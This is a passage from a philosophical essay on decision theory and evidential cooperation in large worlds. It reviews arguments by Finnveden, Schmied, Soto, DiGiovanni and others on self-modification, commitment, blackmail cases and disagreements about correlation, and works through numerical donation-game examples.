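The argument matters for AI because a developer might let a self-modifying AI choose its own decision theory, hoping that it would correct its own faults. Soares and Fallenstein argue that it would correct only some of them. A CDT agent has reason to commit to cooperating with a future copy of itself, but if it can first modify itself only after the copy is made, it won't make that commitment.

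In the Retro Blackmail case, a researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. The AI still has time to modify itself so that it would refuse. If it were the kind of system that did this, the researcher would see that from the original code and not release the virus. But a CDT agent treats the researcher's prediction as fixed, because the prediction depends on the old code. The agent therefore believes that the modification can only turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million, and it might pay as much as $49 million to avoid being modified.

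Soares and Fallenstein add that EDT is unstable "for similar reasons", but neither example shows this. A follower of EDT cooperates with its copy without modifying itself. In Retro Blackmail, modifying itself to refuse payment would be evidence that the researcher had foreseen the refusal, so it would make the change. It does badly only if it has already learned that the virus is out, because it then pays. The examples count against CDT's counterfactuals and against updating, but they give no reason to stop evaluating actions by conditional probabilities.

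If an AI system keeps some of its initial faults, its starting point matters, and developers may influence that starting point unintentionally. The training in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* made a language model more sympathetic to CDT. The researchers think such attitudes could be extremely important in more powerful models. They propose that one team try to produce the effect with more realistic training while another tries to prevent it.

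### The successor Alice would choose

Finnveden investigates what an EDT agent would turn itself into, which he calls "son-of-EDT". In his example, Alice and Bob each deploy a program, and the two programs play the donation game. Each program can be either one that always keeps its dollar or an updateless evidential agent with its deployer's prior and values. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy the updateless agent, and she is almost certain that two such agents would make the same choice. But her decision about what to deploy tells her nothing about what Bob will deploy or what his program will do.

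Alice's updateless agent would pay. Conditional on paying, it has a 50% chance of facing an agent that pays too, so its expected gain is 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. Conditional on keeping its $1, its expected gain is $0, because either kind of opponent would keep theirs too.

Alice calculates differently. She expects Bob's updateless agent, if he deploys one, to reason in the same way and pay, so her chance of receiving $10 is 50% whatever she deploys. She would end up with $4 on average if she deployed the updateless agent and $5 if she deployed the program that keeps its dollar, so she deploys that program.

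The opposite can also happen. Suppose Alice's decision to deploy a program that pays raises the probability that Bob does the same by 0.6, but the two programs have nothing in common. Her expected gain from deploying it is 0.6 × $10 − $1 = $5. If she deployed an ordinary evidential agent instead, it would find no link with Bob's program and keep the dollar, so she needs a successor that will pay anyway.

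Finnveden suspects that this generalises. A parent agent that follows EDT wants its successor to help the agents that the parent's choice was correlated with, regardless of the successor's own correlations. The successor would also look for evidence about who those agents were. It would have to ignore what the parent actually chose, because once it treats that choice as settled, no other agent seems to influence the choice.

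This successor does not follow updateless EDT, at least on the most natural reading. An updateless evidential agent uses the parent's prior but conditions on its own act, whereas Alice conditions on her choice of successor. She also has reasons not to give her successor ordinary EDT. New information could change which agents it resembles, or it could learn too much about its bargaining position. If Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of gaining power, both may benefit from a deal in which whoever gains it helps the other. An agent that learns it has the power before making the deal no longer has that reason to help. Finnveden doesn't know exactly what algorithm would avoid both problems.

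EDT therefore fails Yudkowsky and Soares's test, but the example gives Alice no reason to prefer counterfactuals. If she followed FDT, and neither Bob nor his program computed the function she used to choose, she would also gain a dollar by deploying the program that keeps. The parent and successor disagree because only the successors are alike.

Passing the test also doesn't guarantee good results. In Kollin's example of two approximators, an agent that sets only its own output thinks that no successor could influence the other side, so it is content with a successor that keeps the dollar. If the other agent reasons the same way, both end up with nothing. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* showed that the formula in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper also fails the test in some games between clones with different roles. The version that chooses whole policies passes.

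For supporters of ECL, Finnveden's result matters if people hand decisions over to AI systems. People who follow EDT would want the new systems to help the distant agents whose choices were correlated with the people's own. Distant AI systems might reason much more like the new systems than their makers did, but that alone would not give the people a reason to want the distant systems helped.

### When agents can predict each other

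As in his circle of three, Finnveden assumes that no agent predicts another. He also assumes that choices correlate only because the agents think they may be running similar algorithms.

Without the first assumption, Alice may want a different successor. Suppose that each program can see which program the other parent has deployed before it chooses. An updateless agent can then pay only when it meets another updateless agent, which gives Alice an average of 0.5 × $9 = $4.50. The program that always keeps its dollar now gets nothing, because Bob's updateless agent recognizes it and refuses to pay. Finnveden agrees that the updateless agent would be much better here, and adds that prediction complicates his conclusions more generally. Yudkowsky and Soares's main cases for commitment all involve predictors, so we can't infer from Finnveden's result which successor a follower of EDT would want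 in those cases.

The best successor also depends on which predictors it will meet. Schwarz describes Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts a million in the opaque box only if the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. A builder that expected to meet this demon more often than the usual predictor should want a successor that takes both boxes in the original problem. Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude the case as unfair, which may be reasonable when comparing theories, but a builder also has to prepare its successor for unfair problems.

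### Keeping a commitment

In these examples, an agent has time to choose a successor or bind itself. Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent should act as if it had done so even when it never had the chance. They argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it must also be rational to behave predictably as though one had.

Elias Schmied examined this step in two posts in July 2026. In the first, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, he tries to keep most of FDT's practical advice without it. He proposes that people make a "great commitment" now to do, from then on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. In Parfit's hitchhiker, someone who has made this commitment pays the driver after being rescued from the desert, much as one keeps a promise. They can do so even if they think that paying is irrational by then. Schmied believes that people can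 change themselves in this way, as they do when they resolve to get up early.

He tests the idea on a case adapted from MacAskill. The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box contains a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up, and the left-hand box contains a live bomb. A long-dead predictor put the live bomb there because it expected the person to take the right-hand box on seeing it. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. Judged in advance, a policy of taking the left-hand box saves hours of cleaning but carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. Under FDT, the person should therefore take the box with the live bomb.

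MacAskill regards this as a decisive objection to FDT. Schmied hopes people will find the act easier to understand as loyalty to one's past self. Some readers answered that they would break the commitment rather than die. Another was sure that even now, when not facing the boxes, they would commit to staying alive.

In a comment on Schmied's Substack version, Yudkowsky objected that a follower of CDT who made the commitment would become son-of-CDT, which differs from FDT and loses every race to commit first. Schmied replied that this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been predicting their earlier selves in enough detail to tell the two apart. This reply is weaker for AI systems, since others may have an AI's original code, as in Retro Blackmail. Another commenter pointed out that the commitment would make a person updateless only about what they learned afterwards. They could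 still act on facts they already knew, which a fully updateless theory might require them to ignore.

Wei Dai has a more basic complaint. He doesn't want to concede that people should make their future selves irrational until we have ruled out a more elegant account, on which one does what is rational at all times. Schmied replies that rationality could have two sides, one concerned with choices and the other with commitments. He presents commitment theory as a way to explain the advice to sceptics, but doesn't think it succeeds.

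### An agent that had no time to commit

Schmied's second post, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, considers an AI that faces blackmail as soon as it starts running. Much as in Mechanical Blackmail, a near-perfect predictor demands $100 to keep an embarrassing secret, and does so only when it expects the AI to pay. FDT again recommends refusing, and an agent with time to prepare would have good reason to become one that refuses. But this AI has already received the threat and has made no commitment, so refusing seems only to make things worse.

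He sees three ways to justify refusing:

- Other branches of reality exist, and by refusing, the AI prevents the blackmail in those branches.
- Refusing makes it the case that the blackmail never happened, or makes the reality in which it happened impossible.
- The AI may be the abstract computation that makes its decision, and the result of that computation determines whether anyone is blackmailed in the physical world.

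If the predictor worked by running a detailed simulation, the AI could suspect that it was the simulation. Schmied sets that case aside because FDT can recommend refusing even when the predictor is right only 60% of the time. He thinks something like all three claims is true, but objects that they are metaphysical claims most people don't accept, while Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT requires no particular view of possible worlds.

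Several commenters denied that FDT needs such claims. One pointed out that, in a deterministic world, a CDT agent also imagines acts it will never take, without believing that the worlds where it takes them exist. Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT in the same way. Schmied answers that a CDT agent can bring about any of the worlds it imagines by choosing the corresponding act, whereas an FDT agent has to give weight to worlds in which its present situation never arose.

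Another commenter suggested that the AI could have ordinary beliefs about what exists and judge an act by whether it belongs to the most successful strategy. Schmied asked in what sense refusing is successful for an AI already facing the threat. This suggestion avoids the metaphysics, but the AI then needs a reason to care about the average result across situations it knows it isn't in. Dai said his first post on UDT had allowed either that all mathematical structures exist or that the agent cares directly about what happens in them whether or not they exist. Schmied dismisses the second option as a formal trick because he doubts that anyone cares about worlds they don't, at some level, believe to be real.

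One commenter compared refusing to folding in a single game of poker against an alien. If the best strategy is to fold some of the time and a dice roll selects folding, game theorists would tell the player to fold, and nobody would ask about other realities. Schmied thought the game theorists would be wrong if folding lost money. But the comparison fails because folding loses nothing in expectation, since all the acts that a player randomises between in a Nash equilibrium have the same expected value. The AI that refuses loses something it could have kept.

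The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Schmied's first post, would reject the step from commitments to acts. He thinks CDT correctly identifies the rational act and FDT the rational algorithm, and that Newcomb problems show that the rational algorithm does not always produce the rational act. He compares this to the conflict between judging acts by their own results and judging them by the results of a general rule. If he is right, the fact that an agent would replace its decision theory does not show that the theory is wrong about which acts are rational.

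### What a supporter of ECL has to accept

This dispute is about updating, so it doesn't help anyone choose between conditionals and counterfactuals. An updateless evidential agent would also refuse to pay the $100 and would need the same justification, while an EDT agent that updates would pay and need no justification. In the commitment post, Schmied also separates the choice between EDT and CDT from the question of whether to update. He usually treats the choice between EDT and CDT as less important.

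A commenter on the Substack version thought it might be the more important one in practice, because the commitments EDT recommends could include cooperating with distant civilisations, while CDT's would not. Schmied replied that CDT would recommend this too if it used logical counterfactuals. That brings back the problem of deciding which similar agents a logical counterfactual covers. EDT avoids this problem by using conditional probabilities.

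Schmied at first treated ECL as the one case in which humans would need more than his commitment. After another commenter questioned this, he concluded that ECL requires only the right account of how similar agents' choices are connected, not updatelessness. An evidential agent can therefore take part in ECL without deciding whether to refuse blackmail it has already received.

Updatelessness could still change what ECL recommends. One participant in that discussion argued that an agent that set aside most of what it had observed might no longer have reason to think its own values were common across the universe. It would then give other values more weight. Schmied replied that an agent that set aside everything it had observed would also lose its evidence that the universe is large, and with it the reason to consider ECL.

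## When agents disagree about how correlated they are

Two agents can reason with conditional probabilities and still disagree about what those probabilities are. Suppose Alice and Bob follow EDT and play the donation game. Alice thinks Bob will pay with probability 0.5 if she pays and 0.2 if she keeps her dollar, so her d is 0.3. Bob thinks Alice will pay with probability 0.15 if he pays and 0.1 if he keeps his dollar, so his d is 0.05. Alice therefore estimates that paying is worth $2 more to her than keeping, while Bob estimates that it is worth 50 cents less to him. She pays and he keeps his dollar, so she loses $1 and he gains $10.

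If Alice and Bob compared notes afterwards, neither could show that the other had made a mistake. Alice had given Bob an even chance of keeping. Bob had thought Alice unlikely to pay, but the fact that she paid doesn't prove his estimate wrong. Neither finds out what would have happened if they had chosen differently. A long record of similar games would help, but distant strangers play once and never see the result. This is a drawback of defining dependence by an agent's credences. Alice can use EDT to decide what to do if her d is 0.3, but not to decide whether it should be 0.3, and Bob's figure is also consistent with the rules of probability.

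### Predictions that nobody can check

Martín Soto, writing about acausal trade, argues that experience may never bring agents' estimates of their correlation together. If two agents disagree about whether a mathematical statement is true, one of them will eventually turn out to be wrong. But no calculation could settle a disagreement about whether Fermat's Last Theorem would still hold if the second digit of π were 9.

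Soto thinks evidential correlations are partly like this. Two programs might have each other's source code but be unable to work out in advance what the other will do. One notices that the same training process produced them both and concludes, using rules of thumb that worked on earlier problems, that they will probably make the same choice. It can predict what the other will do given each of its own possible acts, but only the prediction for the act it takes is ever tested. Competition between agents should weed out rules that get checkable facts wrong, but two sets of rules could give the same answers on all those facts and still produce different predictions about acts that nobody takes.

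In one of Soto's examples, Alice considers making a commitment that she hopes will lead to cooperation, but drops the idea because her rules of thumb suggest that Bob would react badly. Bob would have reciprocated, and is surprised that she didn't go ahead. Because Alice never makes the commitment, they fail to cooperate and she has no reason to revise her prediction. Soto says that logical inductors with unlucky starting beliefs can stay stuck like this forever, even as their beliefs about mathematics become arbitrarily accurate. Occasional random experiments might free them, but could also disrupt cooperation that was going well.

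Talking doesn't always help either. If Alice tells Bob "If you say coconut, I will cooperate", Bob learns that her program produces this sentence. He still has to judge what her program would do if he said "coconut", and his rules of thumb may give a different answer from hers.

Soto is still mildly optimistic. He expects powerful agents to discover many of the same rules because those rules work. He guesses there is about a 20% chance that superintelligences fail to coordinate for this reason, if coordinating is all they want. This is an intuitive guess about agents with far more mathematical experience than any human. He says acausal trade researchers already have different intuitions about how strongly they correlate with other kinds of agents.

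### Merging two ways of learning

Soto also proposes a way for such researchers to resolve their disagreement. In the example, two people who want more human happiness are deciding whether to make a few paperclips. They hope that making them would be evidence that a paperclip-maximising AI elsewhere spends a little on human happiness. One thinks the AI will do so with probability 0.9 if they make the paperclips and 0.3 if they don't. The other thinks the correlation is very weak.

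The two people could average their numbers, but Soto would rather compare the rules of thumb that produced them. Those rules also yield predictions about mathematical questions that are unrelated to the AI and whose answers the two people can check. They should give more weight to the rules that do better on those questions. In a logical inductor, the rules are traders, programs that bet on mathematical statements and gain influence when they win. Two inductors could pool their most successful traders. But a trader may have succeeded only because its rivals were weak, so Soto thinks it would be better, though it would take much more computation, to run all the traders in a single inductor that receives all the information either one has received.

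This works only if rules that do well on checkable questions also do well on uncheckable ones. Soto accepts that assumption because all learning depends on something like it. Another risk is that the merged inductor predicts the distant AI's choice too well, so that the group's own choice is no longer evidence about what the AI will do. Civilisations that can't communicate also can't pool their traders. At best, each could work out what a merged inductor would conclude and act on that, if both had the same idea. Soto's proposal therefore suits disagreements among researchers in one place better than disagreements between them and the agents they hope to cooperate with.

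### When evidence about correlation is worth buying

Alice and Bob might instead look for evidence about how similar they are. In Finnveden's version of the donation game, $1 buys $3, so paying is worthwhile only if d exceeds one third. Suppose each agent can press a button that shows whether d is 0.5 or 0.1. If they think the two values are equally likely, d starts at 0.3 and paying loses 10 cents in expectation. If they both press the button and pay only when it shows 0.5, each gains 0.5 × (0.5 × $3 − $1) = $0.25 in expectation, before the cost of pressing. They should press if that cost is below 25 cents. Finnveden concludes that in symmetric cases like this, agents will buy evidence about correlation when it is cheap enough and could change their decision.

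Alice and Bob don't need to agree at the start. If Alice thinks there is only a 10% chance that the button will show 0.5, she should still press it if pressing costs less than 5 cents. They can even profit from their disagreement by, in effect, betting on what the button will show. Suppose Alice still pays when it shows 0.5, but Bob now pays when it shows 0.1, which Alice considers much more likely. Before the cost of pressing, her expected gain rises from 5 cents to 17 cents, while Bob's stays at 25 cents.

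When influence runs in only one direction, the evidence worth buying is less obvious. Finnveden returns to the circle of three, where $1 sends $3 and Alice can influence Bob, Bob Carol, and Carol Alice. He now supposes that each of these links has an even chance of being perfect or absent, independently of the others, and that anyone can check a link for 10 cents. Alice expects the following from three possible policies, given that Bob would adopt the corresponding policy if her link to him is real:

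| Alice helps Carol | Average payment | Expected receipts from Bob | Net gain after any checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Only if Alice can influence Bob | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Only if Carol can influence Alice | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

The second policy does badly because Bob would check whether he can influence Carol, and half the time he would send Alice nothing. Under the third, he checks whether Alice can influence him, so he pays exactly when her choice makes a difference. An EDT agent should therefore investigate who can influence it, and whom it can influence matters only as far as it bears on that question. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and still finds it puzzling.

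Some evidence is harmful because it predictably lowers d. The button doesn't do this, since the two values it may show average 0.3, the same as d before. Finnveden proves that d stays the same on average for any evidence whose probability doesn't depend on the choice in question. But if Carol learns what Alice chose, the probability of that choice becomes 1 whatever Carol does, so her d falls to zero. Evidence that merely helps predict Alice's choice can have a similar effect.

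This could exclude some of the partners supporters of ECL most want. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of answers to common objections by Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred (2024), raises the possibility that distant superintelligences already know everything we do. From their point of view, our choices would be settled, with nothing left to influence. Nguyen and Aldred think that updatelessness might help, and that anyone working on ECL will probably have to decide when to stop learning about other civilisations.

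Finnveden mentions two things a button could reveal. The first is an ordinary fact, which algorithm Bob uses. The second is what Alice would conclude after enough reflection, if she already knows both algorithms but not how to derive a conditional probability from them. Soto's argument concerns the second. If Alice and Bob would reach different conclusions however long they reflected, no button could settle the matter for both.

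### Cooperating despite the disagreement

Agents who continue to disagree about how correlated they are can sometimes still cooperate if they can vary how much they give. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* considers deals in which the two sides contribute unequally. Suppose Alice pays her full dollar, which gives Bob $10, and Bob pays 40 cents, which gives Alice $4. Alice, who puts d at 0.3, expects to gain 0.3 × $4 − $1 = $0.20 by keeping to this deal. Bob, who puts d at 0.05, expects to gain 0.05 × $10 − $0.40 = $0.10. Any payment by Bob between about 33 and 50 cents leaves both better off in expectation.

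Such a deal exists when the product of the two estimates and the two rates of return is more than 1. Here it is 0.3 × 0.05 × 10 × 10 = 1.5. If Bob's d were only 0.03, the product would be 0.9 and no deal would work. Alice and Bob must each know the other's estimate, and they must settle on the same deal without talking. Finnveden suggests that a deal with equal expected gains might be the natural choice, in which case Bob would pay 37.5 cents.

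In a large universe, Alice must also consider the agents who share her values. If she makes a concession, they probably make it too, and each of their concessions is a loss by her standards. Finnveden imagines many agents who want paperclips and many who want staples. Those who want paperclips can make six staples for the price of one paperclip, while the others can make either at the same price. Let d be 0.2 between agents with the same values and 0.1 between agents with different values. Finnveden's condition for a deal becomes:

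(d_AB × d_BA) / (d_AA × d_BB) × r_A × r_B > 1

Here d_AB is how much an agent of Alice's kind thinks its choice shifts that of an agent of Bob's kind, and d_AA is how much it thinks its choice shifts that of another agent of Alice's kind. The terms d_BA and d_BB are the corresponding figures for Bob's kind. Each r is how much a side can give the other per unit it gives up. In the example, the left-hand side is (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.2) × 6 × 1 = 1.5, so a deal is possible.

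Whether a deal exists depends only on the ratios between the values of d. If one researcher thinks all these correlations are ten times weaker than another does, they will still agree about whether a deal exists. The numbers of agents also cancel out, because a more lopsided deal can make up for any difference in numbers. Oesterheld's observation that a weak correlation matters if it holds with enough agents therefore needs qualifying, since a large population makes Alice's own sacrifice negligible but doesn't offset the sacrifices of everyone who shares her values. Disagreements about ECL are mostly about how strongly an agent correlates with those who want different things, compared with those who want the same.

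### Whether correlation follows shared values

Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that this ratio is probably unfavourable. On the model of decision-making he sketches, agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He considers this a key reason to doubt that ECL should guide what humans and early AI systems do, and thinks it probably applies to advanced superintelligences too.

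Jim Buhler gives a step-by-step argument for a similar conclusion in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, which he wrote in 2023 and now considers superseded by DiGiovanni's work. He thinks agents' decisions are usually linked because the agents have a common origin, such as shared genes, experiences or design, which also shapes what they value. For example, if Alice plays a Prisoner's Dilemma after lunch, her choice is much more likely to match that of Alice before lunch than that of a random ECL believer elsewhere in the universe. So the agents she correlates with mostly want what she wants. Any that want something else are an unrepresentative group whose values she can't predict, and if she guesses those values wrong, she gives something up for nothing.

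Buhler also stresses that correlation is fragile, though this is less damaging to ECL than his point about common origins. Alice might respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or on who presented it. But this would also weaken her correlation with people who share her values, and by Finnveden's condition it counts against ECL only if it weakens her correlation with people who don't share them more. For simplicity, Buhler also treats correlation as all or nothing, which makes small differences look more destructive than they need to be.

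How damaging this is depends on each side's rate of return, meaning how much good it can do by the other's standards for each unit it gives up by its own. If correlation between agents with different values is a quarter as strong as correlation between agents who share values, the two rates must multiply to more than 16 for a deal to benefit both sides. In Oesterheld's example, both rates are 100, so a deal would still be worthwhile unless correlation across values were less than a hundredth as strong as correlation within them. Opportunities that good may be rare, and agents must be able to recognise them. Nguyen and Aldred report that Oesterheld values acting on ECL about as much as multiplying his resources, and those of correlated agents who share his values, by 1.5 to 5. If DiGiovanni and Buhler are right, the multiplier for a human today is close to 1, which means almost no gain.

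### A commitment that many agents might make

Nguyen and Aldred are more hopeful because they think agents can cooperate through a single abstract decision. An agent would commit to doing its best, from then on, for the combined values of everyone it cooperates with through ECL. They are optimistic that this idea would occur naturally to many different agents, that agents can make such commitments, and that all of them are in a fairly similar position when deciding whether to make them. If so, a civilisation that can build telescopes and one that can only plant forests are still deciding whether to make the same commitment, and each can work out the details later.

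This would solve one problem, which is that agents with different options may not know which of their acts correspond. It might also help with the problem DiGiovanni raises. Whether Alice makes the commitment could depend more on how she judges a general argument than on what she wants, and agents with very different values might judge that argument the same way. Agents with different values would then be correlated nearly as strongly as agents who share the same values.

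A commenter on their post calls this a crux for how relevant ECL is and doubts that people can make the commitment. Intending to help others' values doesn't ensure that Alice will do so later, when she faces a particular choice in particular circumstances. What she does then will be evidence mainly about agents in circumstances like hers. She could try to change herself now, for example by spending time with people who have other values, but that is also a particular choice, and distant agents may have nothing comparable. The commenter would also be wary of irreversibly changing their values because of such a complicated argument. An AI system that could rewrite its own goals might find the commitment easier to make, so the objection is stronger against humans.

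Nguyen and Aldred acknowledge that agents may fall into several clusters, correlated within each cluster but not across clusters. They don't think this makes ECL irrelevant, though they know of unpublished work arguing that it is irrelevant because agents have different options. Neither side has observations of distant agents, and both rely largely on intuitions about how minds make abstract decisions.

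### Whether shared functions would settle it

A proponent of FDT might say that these problems all come from treating dependence as a matter of opinion. Soares and Levinstein look instead at whether Alice and Bob run the same function, which seems to be a fact about them regardless of what either believes.

MacAskill uses his example of the two calculators to argue that physics doesn't settle this fact. He adds that some part of the American economy might happen to match an agent's algorithm, and the agent would then have to suppose that the economy changed along with its choice. A commenter on *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* replies that the two calculators do run the same algorithm, because knowing what one displays makes it easier to work out what the other displays. This test is sensible, but its result depends on which shortcuts the person applying it can see,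 so two reasoners with different rules of thumb could get different results, which is Soto's problem again.

MacAskill also describes a predictor who relies on nationality, because Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and English people tend to take both. This predictor runs nothing like the agent's algorithm, so an FDT agent should presumably ignore the correlation and take both boxes. He then imagines a series of predictors, each slightly more like one that models the agent's reasoning. At some point FDT must switch to recommending one box, and two followers of FDT could disagree about where. EDT's recommendation also switches when d crosses a threshold. But near that threshold the two options are almost equally good, so an EDT agent loses little from a small error about d. An FDT agent that wrongly decides a predictor counts as running its algorithm may lose much more by its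 own standard.

Even if there is always a fact about whether two agents run the same function, Alice and Bob can be unsure of it. If Alice has a credence of 0.3 that they do, Bob has a credence of 0.05, and neither sees any other link between them, they will make the same calculations as at the beginning. Alice pays, Bob doesn't, and Alice loses $1. However, inspecting both programs could now show who was closer to the truth. This is an advantage when the programs are available, as they are to a developer running many copies of one model. But two evidential agents could also inspect the programs, and if they found exact copies, they would agree that d was close to 1.

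When agents are only similar, inspecting them may not be enough to settle how correlated they are under either theory. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* asks whether a change in the output of one version of Claude would change that of the next. Someone could have the complete code of both and still not know how to answer. Several accounts of what would happen in the impossible case where the first version's output differs may fit everything anyone can check. Soto says his argument applies equally to people who think some mathematical facts cause others.

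Followers of either theory can disagree about what distant agents are like, which of those agents' acts correspond to one's own, and what a similar reasoner would do if one chose differently. Only the first disagreement is about ordinary facts, and the agents are too far away for anyone to check even those. Followers of FDT can also disagree about what counts as the same function, which evidential agents don't have to settle before they estimate d.
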